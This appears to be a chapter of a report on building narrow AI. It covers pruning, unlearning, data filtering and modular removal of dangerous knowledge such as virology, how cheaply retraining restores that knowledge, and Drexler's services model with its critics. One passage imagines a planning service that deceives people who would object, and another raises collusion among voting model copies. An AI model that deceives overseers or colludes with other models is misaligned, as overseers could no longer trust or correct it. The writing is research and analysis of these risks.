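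The causal theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, which is often the hard part, and it covers only decisions that don't alter the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending it in 2025 to some series of decisions in which actions do alter the environment. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with every possible local change to every variable and every mixture of such changes, which no pharmacist could do.

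Within these limits, the theorem gives a clearer boundary than Fodor's remark about botany and astronomy. An agent that adapts to any change must model whatever influences its results and can omit the rest. A program that orders a hospital's drugs must model factories, influenza, surgeons' habits and refrigerators, but not Roman history. It must model how an outbreak affects demand, but probably not how anyone might construct a virus. That is still a lot to model, and the hospital can reduce it only by deciding beforehand which changes the program will leave to the pharmacist.

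## Training, trimming and filtering models to make them narrow

The theorems about world models set a lower limit on what a capable agent must learn, but a developer who wants a narrow system also needs to enforce an upper limit. She can train a network only on its intended task, trim a general model, or filter unwanted subjects out of the training text. Researchers have tried all three on fairly small models. They have been much better at producing a model without knowledge of a subject than at keeping that knowledge out once someone else can retrain the model.

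### Learning a narrow skill from scratch

Michaud and colleagues studied training from scratch with an artificial task they fully controlled. The network receives a string of zeros and ones. A few of these digits are switches, and the rest are data. Each switch goes with certain fixed positions in the data, and when it is on, the network must output whether those positions hold an odd or an even number of ones. When several switches are on, the network must give one answer for all of their positions together. It must learn from examples which positions belong to which switch.

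Suppose switch A goes with positions 1 to 3, switch B goes with positions 4 to 6, and the data are 101100. With only A on, the answer is "even", because positions 1 to 3 hold two ones. With only B on, it is "odd", because positions 4 to 6 hold a single one. With both on, it is "odd", because there are three ones in total. A network that already has the two smaller answers can work out the combined answer without using the data again, since an even number plus an odd number is always odd.

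The real experiment used 64 data digits and four switches, each assigned four of the digits, so the combined task depended on 16 digits. Of 40 networks trained on the four simple subtasks as well as the combined task, 27 learned the combined task, typically within 200 million examples. None of 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it within two billion examples.

The combined task is hard to learn directly because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance, because the missing digit is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged. Training works through small changes that each reduce the network's errors a little, and here almost no small change does. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network that has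 already learned the simple subtasks only has to combine their four answers.

Michaud and colleagues propose roughly this explanation. They found that networks with two hidden layers learned the combined task much faster than networks with one, which fits the explanation because the second layer can combine what the first has computed. But networks with one hidden layer also benefited from the broader training, so combining smaller answers can't be the whole explanation.

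Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects as strong. The extra training that helped was also closely related to the goal, since every simple subtask was part of the combined one. A drug-ordering program, for example, might need practice at counting stock and forecasting demand as well as examples of finished orders, but the experiment gives no reason to teach it unrelated subjects. The experiment is still evidence against relying only on examples of a job to teach everything the job requires. A developer may have to know which simpler skills the job builds on, and if she doesn't, the easy solution is to train on everything. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why general models do so well at narrow tasks.

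### Cutting down a general model

If broad training helps, a developer can train a model broadly and then remove what she doesn't need. *Pruning* deletes parts of a trained network, such as individual neurons. Michaud and colleagues measured how much switching off each neuron changed the network's error on the wanted task, and deleted the neurons with the smallest effect first. *Distillation* trains a small network to reproduce a large network's outputs, including the probabilities the large network assigns to wrong answers.

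Pruning would be simple if each skill had its own neurons, but nothing in ordinary training encourages that. Michaud and colleagues therefore tried a group-sparsity penalty, which pushes a network to do without whole neurons. During some extra training on the wanted task, the network minimises

*L* + λ Σ<sub>*g*</sub> √( Σ<sub>*i* in *g*</sub> θ<sub>*i*</sub>² ),

where *L* is its error on that task, each group *g* contains the weights θ<sub>*i*</sub> of the connections into and out of one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum. If both weights shrink to a tenth of their size, it adds 0.5. The saving stays proportional to the shrinkage all the way down, so a neuron that contributes almost nothing to the task shrinks to zero. A penalty on the plain squares would fall from 25 to 0.25 and then have hardly any further effect, which would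 leave many small weights in place.

In one test, researchers trained small networks on two unrelated combined skills of the odd-or-even kind, then tried to keep one and delete the other. Without the penalty, pruning quickly damaged the wanted skill, though a little retraining could repair it. But even when they pruned as much as the wanted skill could survive, retraining often brought back some of the unwanted skill too. The skills were entangled, meaning they depended on some of the same neurons. How entangled they were varied greatly with each network's random starting numbers, so a developer could not have predicted it from the task. With the penalty, the researchers could prune further, and the unwanted skill did not come back at any level of pruning.

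They then tried more natural tasks. For handwritten digits, they wanted a small network that recognised the even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a larger network took fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch, and it was the only approach that consistently worked with fewer than 25 neurons. For language, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and retrained it on Python programs. This produced better Python models than distillation or training from scratch did with the same model size and amount of new data. This somewhat favours pruning, because the comparison doesn't count the data used to train the original general model.

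The penalty was less useful for the language model, where pruning and retraining alone was more efficient. After moderate retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed to matter least to Python, so the method did not find separate Python neurons, if the model had any.

Michaud and colleagues showed that pruning can make a general model smaller and keep it good at one thing. Safety depends on the model also losing its other abilities, but they did not check whether the pruned digit networks and language models had lost them. A pruned model that retained some virology knowledge would have scored just as well.

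### Unlearning a subject after training

Unlearning leaves a model at its full size and changes its weights to suppress one subject. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to shift its internal activity towards a random pattern on text about that subject and to keep its activity on other text unchanged.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for a method that would remove a chosen ability, spare related ones and withstand retraining. They tested methods on public models with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using harmless subjects such as geography, film directors and the programming language Perl. None of the methods met all three requirements.

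Some models still recognised facts that they would no longer state. Two models that had learned to refuse geography questions refused all 159 in a test, but still picked the right answer about 91% of the time when it was among the options, compared with 96% for the unaltered model. RMU did no better. When it edited the deepest of the three layers tried, the models still recognised every fact tested. All 24 RMU versions, across the three layers, damaged other abilities more than the researchers' limit allowed.

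Removing a skill caused different problems. Proud and Fram tested a model's Perl ability by running the programs it wrote. When they edited all 36 layers of the model, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, so it was hard to stop at the right moment. In five later runs, they tried to stop once Perl was gone but before other skills suffered, and three runs damaged Bash, another programming language, before Perl was gone. They then added Bash to the skills that training should preserve, but all five new runs still damaged it first. Edits to a single layer were cleaner, but the models regained at least half of their lost Perl ability after training on only eight examples.

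Perl and Bash have a lot in common, so it isn't surprising that a model uses some of the same weights for both. The dangerous and useful parts of biology presumably have at least as much in common.

Other work mostly agrees. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports the conclusion that unlearning, like ordinary safety training, mainly obscures knowledge instead of removing it. It also describes a side effect in which the model answers permitted questions less well when they contain words from the removed subject. A model that had unlearned virology might therefore give a hospital poor answers about flu vaccines. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evaluations in which retraining recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had suppressed.

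The effects of newer unlearning methods may last longer. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how training updates a network's weights, and less of the removed text came back during retraining for every unlearning objective tested. One version stayed close to a model that had never seen the text. The test was fairly mild, though, because the retraining used only a tenth of the removed material. Bruijns and colleagues (2026) find in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* that an unbalanced order of training material can leave a model's skills less entangled, so that later changes affect only their target. If this holds for large models, it is best to separate skills before the model learns them.

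### Filtering the training text

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data leaves nothing to unlearn later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They filtered the data to limit what models learned about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and restored about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

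The researchers measured the result with harmless questions on related topics. Someone who doesn't know the subject can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version.

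Filtering did not measurably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an ordering program with common sense and no virology, but such tests would probably miss the loss that Fodor's argument predicts. Most of their questions belong to one subject, such as law or history, unlike the question of how many masks to order, where virology matters less obviously. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. Their models were also weak by current standards, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original biology questions.

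The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which a company might do for innocent reasons, quickly weakened the added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They think good training material is harder to get than computing power, and note that the fairly harmless questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to prepare.

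Filtering works less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be offensive or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering could remove a model's knowledge of virology but probably not a tendency to deceive.

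A filter that removes whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medical ability while keeping ability in biology, a neighbouring subject. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced biology ability less than removing documents did. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

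The models trained without medical tokens scored near chance on two medical exams. Compared with an unfiltered model, they did slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects. Retraining could restore their ability to predict medical text, but it took 13 times as much text as for a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU. The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, and they learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did. So a developer may be able to teach a model to decline questions about a subject it barely knows.

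Developers who filter training data still have to decide where a subject ends. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an attempt to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the articles classified as biology, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, because those articles contain biology too. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text *about* medicine, but the aim is to remove text that makes a model *better* at medicine, some of which may be about something else.

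The cleanest separation so far between removed and retained abilities comes from models that were already narrow. Protein language models learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences, much as ordinary language models predict words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at viral proteins and almost unchanged on others, and the largest became slightly better at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models' predictions of mutation effects improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models' did on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

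Knowledge of viruses apparently contributed almost nothing to the rest of what these models did, so in at least some real domains a developer can leave out large pieces without measurably weakening the rest. But further training on the missing families restored the lost ability for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, and most of the relevant data is public. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. They trained only one model of each kind, and they measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

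### Suppression and removable modules

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the effects of filtering last longer by also training the model against the unwanted subject, which was again medicine. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, which made the model slightly worse at predicting it.

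They compared four methods on models with about a billion parameters. The first two columns of results give the increase in loss, a measure of how improbable a model finds the correct answer, so higher numbers mean less ability. The last column gives the amount of medical text that restored a model's predictions of medical papers to the level of an unfiltered model:

| | Loss on medical questions | Loss on biology questions | Text needed to undo (million tokens) |
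|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 |
| Removing tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 |
| Removing documents, with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 |

Unlearning looks best before any retraining, when its medical answers are the worst of the four, but it is almost as easy to undo as filtering alone. Suppression took 20 times as much text to undo as filtering alone. That advantage was only threefold in the smallest models, so it seems to grow with model size. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, though less so than unlearning or removing tokens did. Even after the longest retraining that Glarou and Jaggi tried, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one. However, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model originally trained on.

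A developer may also want to give only a few trusted users access to a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to each layer of a network for each sensitive subject. When the network trains on virology text, the virology modules always learn from it, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. The developer can later delete the virology modules and leave the rest.

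Roland and colleagues tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After they deleted the module for one subject, the model performed about as badly on it as a model that had never trained on that subject, and was about as hard to retrain. One training run was enough to produce a model with any combination of the four subjects, while filtering would require a separate run for each combination. They also tested an unlearning method, which looked effective at first, but retraining the model reversed most of its effect.

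Deleting modules also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. A filter can remove only text that someone has identified. With half of the labels missing, filtered models performed as well on the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training, while models with deleted modules performed only as well as one 60% of the way through. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise, it absorbs most of what the network learns from similar text, labelled or not. *Beyond Data Filtering* found that unlabelled examples of the unwanted material did mainly change the part of the network reserved for that material.

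These results come from models with at most 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models. They also explain that removal gets more effective with size only when each model is compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. The larger models are still better than the smaller ones at the subjects meant to be removed.

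### Missing facts and missing reasoning

A model that was not trained on virology texts lacks facts about virology, but it may still be able to reason well enough to use those facts if someone supplied them, or to work some of them out. Most of the methods above remove facts, and their results give little evidence about whether the reasoning ability remains.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial for one with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Another method, called circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a subject, and models treated this way did badly even when given the abstract. The two methods worked better together than alone, though the combination did not withstand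 every attack the researchers tried.

Like the reader in Samuels's library, who knows few facts but can take any book from the shelves, a filtered model with a search tool can look up what it wasn't taught. It therefore isn't ignorant in the way that a narrow system should be. O'Brien and colleagues observe that this may matter less than it seems, because a person who can search for dangerous information doesn't need a model to find it. That is a fair point about isolated facts, but it is less convincing for a task that requires combining many papers, where a capable model would help most.

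Their questions were easy by design, so they don't show that a filtered model could carry out such a task. Rathi and Radford's models suggest that losing a whole subject can leave a deeper gap. One model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and a model so confused about basic categories might learn little from a good paragraph on bone cysts. But that model was small, and Rathi and Radford worry that much larger ones could pick up a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt or a search result.

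A capable model might also work out missing facts from related ones. Maiwald and colleagues saw a modest version of this when further training on non-viral data alone restored some of their filtered models' ability with viral proteins. In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether removing knowledge would still be useful once models could rederive it. The reply was that it would, because a developer could monitor what the model was reading and step in, and the model would have to do much more work. Rathi and Radford argue similarly that a model that has to reason at length about a subject gives monitoring systems more to examine. These are good arguments for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but they don't apply to one that anyone can download, because nobody is monitoring it.

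Removing a model's ability to reason would have a longer-lasting effect, but people want models that can reason. Reading a paper critically, planning an experiment and looking for the cause of an unexpected result take much the same skills in virology as in cancer research. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate an unwanted capability from wanted ones when they overlap substantially.

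How much overlap to expect depends on where a general model's ability comes from, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. If it comes from many circuits for particular tasks, engineers should in principle be able to copy the circuits for one job without the rest. If it comes from a single general method of reasoning, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be very hard to build. The removal experiments support a mixed answer. Knowledge of viral proteins can be removed with almost no damage to other abilities, removing knowledge of Perl also removes some knowledge of Bash, and nobody has yet removed the ability to learn from a page of text while leaving a model that is useful for much else.

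A program that reasons well but has no training in virology might be enough for a hospital. In an outbreak, staff could give it a briefing on the new virus, and it would adjust its orders. But this works only because the program can use facts that its developers kept out of its training, and it would work just as well for anyone else who could give it a document.

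## Dividing a large task among narrow services

A hospital could try to get good drug orders by dividing the job among several programs that each know a little, instead of using one that knows everything. How well this works depends on how much information has to pass between them. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) argued that the parts of most complex systems in nature and society affect one another surprisingly little, and explained why such systems are much easier to build than others.

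### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within each room will be about equally warm, but the rooms will still differ. After a few days the whole building will be at one temperature.

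He concluded that, in general, each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period. Over a long period the others do affect it, but only through some total or average. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room, rather than one per cubicle, is enough to predict what happens next.

A table makes the idea exact. Its entry *r*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of temperature difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below a small limit ε. Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems have a table like this, and even fewer if the limit is stricter, but he thought they were common in practice. Employees deal mostly with their own department, and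 the price of a good depends mainly on the prices of a few others. He noted that consumption is an exception in the economy because it has strong links to most industries. Patients are a similar exception in a hospital, because a change in their condition can affect every part of drug ordering.

### A recall and a strike

Suppose the hospital uses three programs. The forecasting program uses stock counts and admissions to estimate how much of each drug the wards will use next week. It sends a table of drugs and quantities to the purchasing program, which holds suppliers' prices and delivery times and drafts the orders. The checking program compares each draft with the budget, the space in the refrigerators and past orders. If an order is more than twice the usual size, the checking program holds it until a pharmacist approves it.

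In an ordinary week, this system is nearly decomposable. The forecasting program may use hundreds of figures about wards and patients, but the purchasing program needs only one total per drug.

Then the maker of a blood thinner recalls several batches because of contamination. The notice goes to the purchasing program, which handles all messages from suppliers, and staff take 300 vials off the shelf. The forecasting program records only that stock has fallen by 300. It counts the missing vials as used, so it predicts high demand for a drug that nobody can buy. It also predicts ordinary demand for the substitute, which every patient on the blood thinner is about to need. The purchasing program could order more of the substitute in response to the notice, but it would need the number of patients, which only the forecasting program has, and the conversion between the two drugs' doses, which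 neither program stores because its usual work doesn't require it. Even if the purchasing program correctly orders five times the usual amount, the checking program holds the order as a probable mistake.

A truck drivers' strike that starts in ten days and may last three weeks requires different facts to cross the boundaries:

| Fact | Program that has it | Program that needs it | Likely result if it doesn't cross |
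|---|---|---|---|
| The strike may last three weeks | Purchasing | Forecasting | The forecast covers only one week |
| Demand in a bad month, as well as the average | Forecasting | Purchasing | The reserve runs out in the third week |
| The refrigerators hold two weeks' stock | Checking | Purchasing | Vaccines arrive and spoil |
| The reason for the large orders | Purchasing | Checking | Orders wait for approval until the strike begins |
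| Which deliveries will be late | Purchasing | Forecasting | The forecast includes operations that surgeons will postpone |

The late deliveries cause the most trouble. Normally demand determines what the hospital buys, but surgeons who expect a shortage postpone operations, so what the hospital can buy now also determines demand. The two programs have to keep exchanging figures until they agree. Adding a "strike" column to the table would not help much, because if the nurses strike instead of the truck drivers, planned operations stop and demand falls.

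A separate column for every kind of event would have the same weakness as scripts. The designer could instead let the programs send each other notes in ordinary language. A note can contain any fact, but the sender has to identify which programs need it and the receiver has to work out what it implies, so both would need broad knowledge. In Simon's terms, the links between the programs are weak in most weeks but strong in the weeks when good orders matter most.

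### When every step has to be right

A divided job also has more places to go wrong. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and a failure at one step makes failure at another no more likely, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

For 1,000 steps the chance is about 0.00004.

Simon used the same arithmetic to argue *for* dividing things up. In his story, two watchmakers named Tempus and Hora make watches of 1,000 parts, and there is a 1% chance that the phone rings while either of them is adding any one part. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. He therefore has to add 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which he manages about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones, so a call costs him only a few parts' work. Simon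 estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (A more exact calculation gives about 2,000.)

Hora does well because a finished unit stays finished. Simon's example of a safe with ten dials suggests that getting the same benefit in problem solving requires a way to tell that one part is right before the others are solved. Each dial has 100 settings, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500, because he can find each setting separately and never has to touch that dial again.

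Checking each step reliably makes a long task much more likely to succeed. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of failure, and a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes, sends those back for another attempt, and never rejects good work. The failure rate per step drops to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

Where nobody has such a checker, several copies of a model can attempt the same step and vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse a rule under which copies keep voting until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, which must be more than one half, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the step comes out right with probability

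1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>].

With *p* at 0.99, the chance of completing the whole job is:

| Lead required (*k*) | 100 steps | One million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 37% | almost zero |
| 2 | 99% | almost zero |
| 3 | 99.99% | 36% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a few extra votes per step are enough for a very large job. But the computation needed rises quickly if each copy has to do several steps before the vote, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

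Voting removes only the mistakes that copies make independently. If three copies of the forecasting program all lack information about the recall, they will make the same mistake, and adding more copies won't help. The formula therefore doesn't cover errors caused by information that was never passed to the program.

### Services that build other services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the most ambitious plan for dividing work among AI systems. Drexler argued that a large collection of AI services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, could do everything people hope to get from a single general machine. Each service, roughly, delivers a bounded result with bounded resources and time.

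Drexler's main example is translation, a task that starts with one text and ends with another. A translation service might do better with a deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. Drexler welcomed this, because he thought that training a system for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge to translating. His services therefore have narrow tasks but can have knowledge of any breadth. His argument assumes that people can split valuable tasks, but not that each part can be done with only local knowledge, so it doesn't support a plan to keep virology out of a model.

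The collection becomes comprehensive because some of the services build others. Drexler lists the tasks involved, including interpreting a client's request, suggesting designs, asking for clarification, developing and testing a system, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. After its first bad recall, the hospital might ask for help with the next one. One service would ask the pharmacists what went wrong, and a second would propose a program that reads recall notices and corrects the stock counts. A third would train the program on old notices, and a fourth would test it before anyone relied on it, leaving the hospital with a program that handles recalls but cannot build anything itself.

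Drexler's case against unified agents starts with AI research, which consists of tasks that people now do. If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over these too, and the technology can then improve faster and faster without any single system that rewrites itself. He concluded that general agents offer "no compelling value", because a collection of services that can produce a new service for any new task can do whatever such an agent could. He also saw practical advantages in separating development from use. A product that stays fixed after release is easier to test beforehand, and developers can pool the experience of many copies, as when they train self-driving cars on the millions of miles that a whole fleet drives in a day.

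He didn't claim that this would be safe by default. The report warns that services could help malicious people or help someone build a dangerous agent, and it calls for more study of how to keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

### Whether integrated systems win anyway

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report, agreed that collections of services would probably come first, because they need less data and computing power. But he expected integrated systems to overtake them on most tasks. In computer vision and language processing, researchers used to chain together separately designed parts, but networks trained as a whole later did better. Shah accepted that a modular system would cope better with situations unlike those it was trained on, which matters a lot to a hospital during a shortage.

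Drexler replied that integrated agents only seem simpler because their workings are hidden, and that whatever lets one network combine its skills should also work between separate services. He thought the record of training networks as a whole was misleading, because each of those networks had one kind of task, whereas a broad range of tasks has no single end result to train for. He also expected few direct links between skills as different as organic synthesis, traffic planning and ancient Greek. This is Simon's near-decomposability applied to knowledge. Drexler believed this structure comes from the tasks themselves, while Shah suspected it comes from the limits of human minds, which can't keep many connections in view at once.

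Neither had evidence to settle the matter, but a reader suggested training two networks on unrelated tasks, with connections between them, to see whether training strengthens the connections. The removal experiments described earlier are a rough substitute. They suggest that the answer depends on the subjects, since viral proteins separated cleanly from other proteins but Perl and Bash did not separate.

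Part of Drexler's reply also weakens his case for safety. He had argued that overseers could limit and inspect what passes between services, even if each service was opaque inside. But he allowed that, to match the flexibility of an integrated system, services might exchange long lists of numbers that people can't read, and developers might jointly train services that often work together. Shah pointed out that more integration makes it harder to tell what information a service lacks. For example, if two hospital programs learn to exchange a list of numbers instead of a table of drugs and quantities, their orders may improve, but staff can no longer read what passes between them.

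Two years later, Shah described the competition as a moving boundary. At any given time, structured systems do the most complex tasks that AI can do. Integrated systems gradually take over those tasks, while people find harder ones for structured systems. His description has held up fairly well. Single language models have taken over translation and summarising, and engineers now build structured systems out of whole language models.

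Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) raised a different objection, that one part of the collection will contain the general intelligence. In the hospital, that part would be whatever reads the recall notice, works out that it affects the forecast, the substitute and the order limit, and sends each program the information it needs. Even if the other three programs stayed narrow, the hospital would still have a general system. Drexler's report treats coordination as another service. That is consistent, since he never required services to have narrow knowledge, but it means his plan doesn't avoid building a system with general knowledge.

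Shah and Wei Dai, another reader of the report, discussed the separate question of whether the coordinator would be dangerous. Dai imagined someone connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and both to the internet. Shah first replied that the combination would have no drive to acquire power, since each part does a small, bounded job. Dai answered that a service asked for a plan to cure cancer might produce one that involves deceiving the people who would object. Shah conceded that he had been wrong, and that the dangerous goals would now be in the plan. People can at least read a plan before anyone acts on it, which is an advantage over a system that plans invisibly, but only as long as the plans remain readable and someone reads them.

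Later critics complained that the report, which came out a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, had missed foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In a 2023 update, Drexler agreed that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas language models let one general technology translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that unified agents would be more complicated to build, and he now thought that people probably would build them. But he stood by the main idea. Developers narrow a general model to a role with further training and instructions, so he thought generality makes specialisation easier. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is more useful or safer than an equally capable group with separate roles.

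Drexler's update describes well how companies use language models, but the services it describes lack most of what attracted people who wanted narrow AI. If every service is the same general model with different instructions, each is narrow only in its task and permissions, and a client can get a different service by changing the instructions.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at the technology company Cognizant, used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle to test how far a task can be divided. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, language models that had to produce the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed completely with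 more.

The researchers used separate calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, for each move. Each call received the disk positions, the previous move and a strategy, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong and to repeat the same mistakes. The system made every move correctly. A few steps were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

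The researchers divided the task themselves, deciding that each move was one step and that only the disk positions had to pass between steps. They also wrote the strategy into every prompt. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Models often propose this strategy themselves, so supplying it gave them little extra help, and Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution and leaving insight for later. Still, the puzzle is very different from a drug shortage, because everything that could matter fits into a list of 20 disks, and a short conventional program could produce the same moves.

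In a smaller experiment, the models also found the decomposition themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the answers, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the simpler problems. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, well above a single agent's results. This is promising, but textbooks have taught ways to split up a multiplication for centuries. Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question whether some important problems have no workable decomposition, or have one that is too hard to find.

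They also argue that extreme division is safer because a model that receives only one small step has a limited view of the world, and auditors can inspect each exchange. They add that small models are good enough for most of the work, and that running several independently on each step makes it harder for them to collude. Each call does receive limited information, but GPT-4.1-mini is a general-purpose model that has learned about far more than disks, so each call is narrow only in its task and input. The claim about collusion is also weaker when every voter is a copy of the same model. Drexler had suggested that collusion is easy to prevent among systems with different knowledge and roles, some of which compete to find fault with the others' proposals.

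### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Most jobs are less tidy than the puzzle, and the benefits of dividing them vary widely. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step limits what can come next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

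Kim and colleagues attribute this to information lost in communication. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory, while a team has to condense the same information into messages and loses some of it. The loss matters little when members can study separate aspects of a company and pool their results, but it matters a great deal when each decision depends on the details of the one before. Ordering drugs is more like the financial task in an ordinary week, but more like the planning game during a strike.

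Checking made a large difference here too. Teams whose members worked separately and without review multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator. Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks that required many tools, and on tasks where a single agent could do more than about 45% of the work. These thresholds are rough, because Kim and colleagues' formula explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores. The formula was better at predicting which design would work best, and was right for 87% of the configurations that weren't used to fit it.

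The fixed budget makes the comparison between designs fair, but it puts teams at some disadvantage because each agent gets only a share of it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also gives single agents and teams equal amounts of thinking, and finds that single agents do better on questions that require linking several facts. In one of its team designs, a planner divides the question into steps, each worker has instructions to think only about its own step, and a final agent combines the results without trying to solve the question itself. No agent in this design is responsible for checking whether the answer to one step makes a later step unnecessary.

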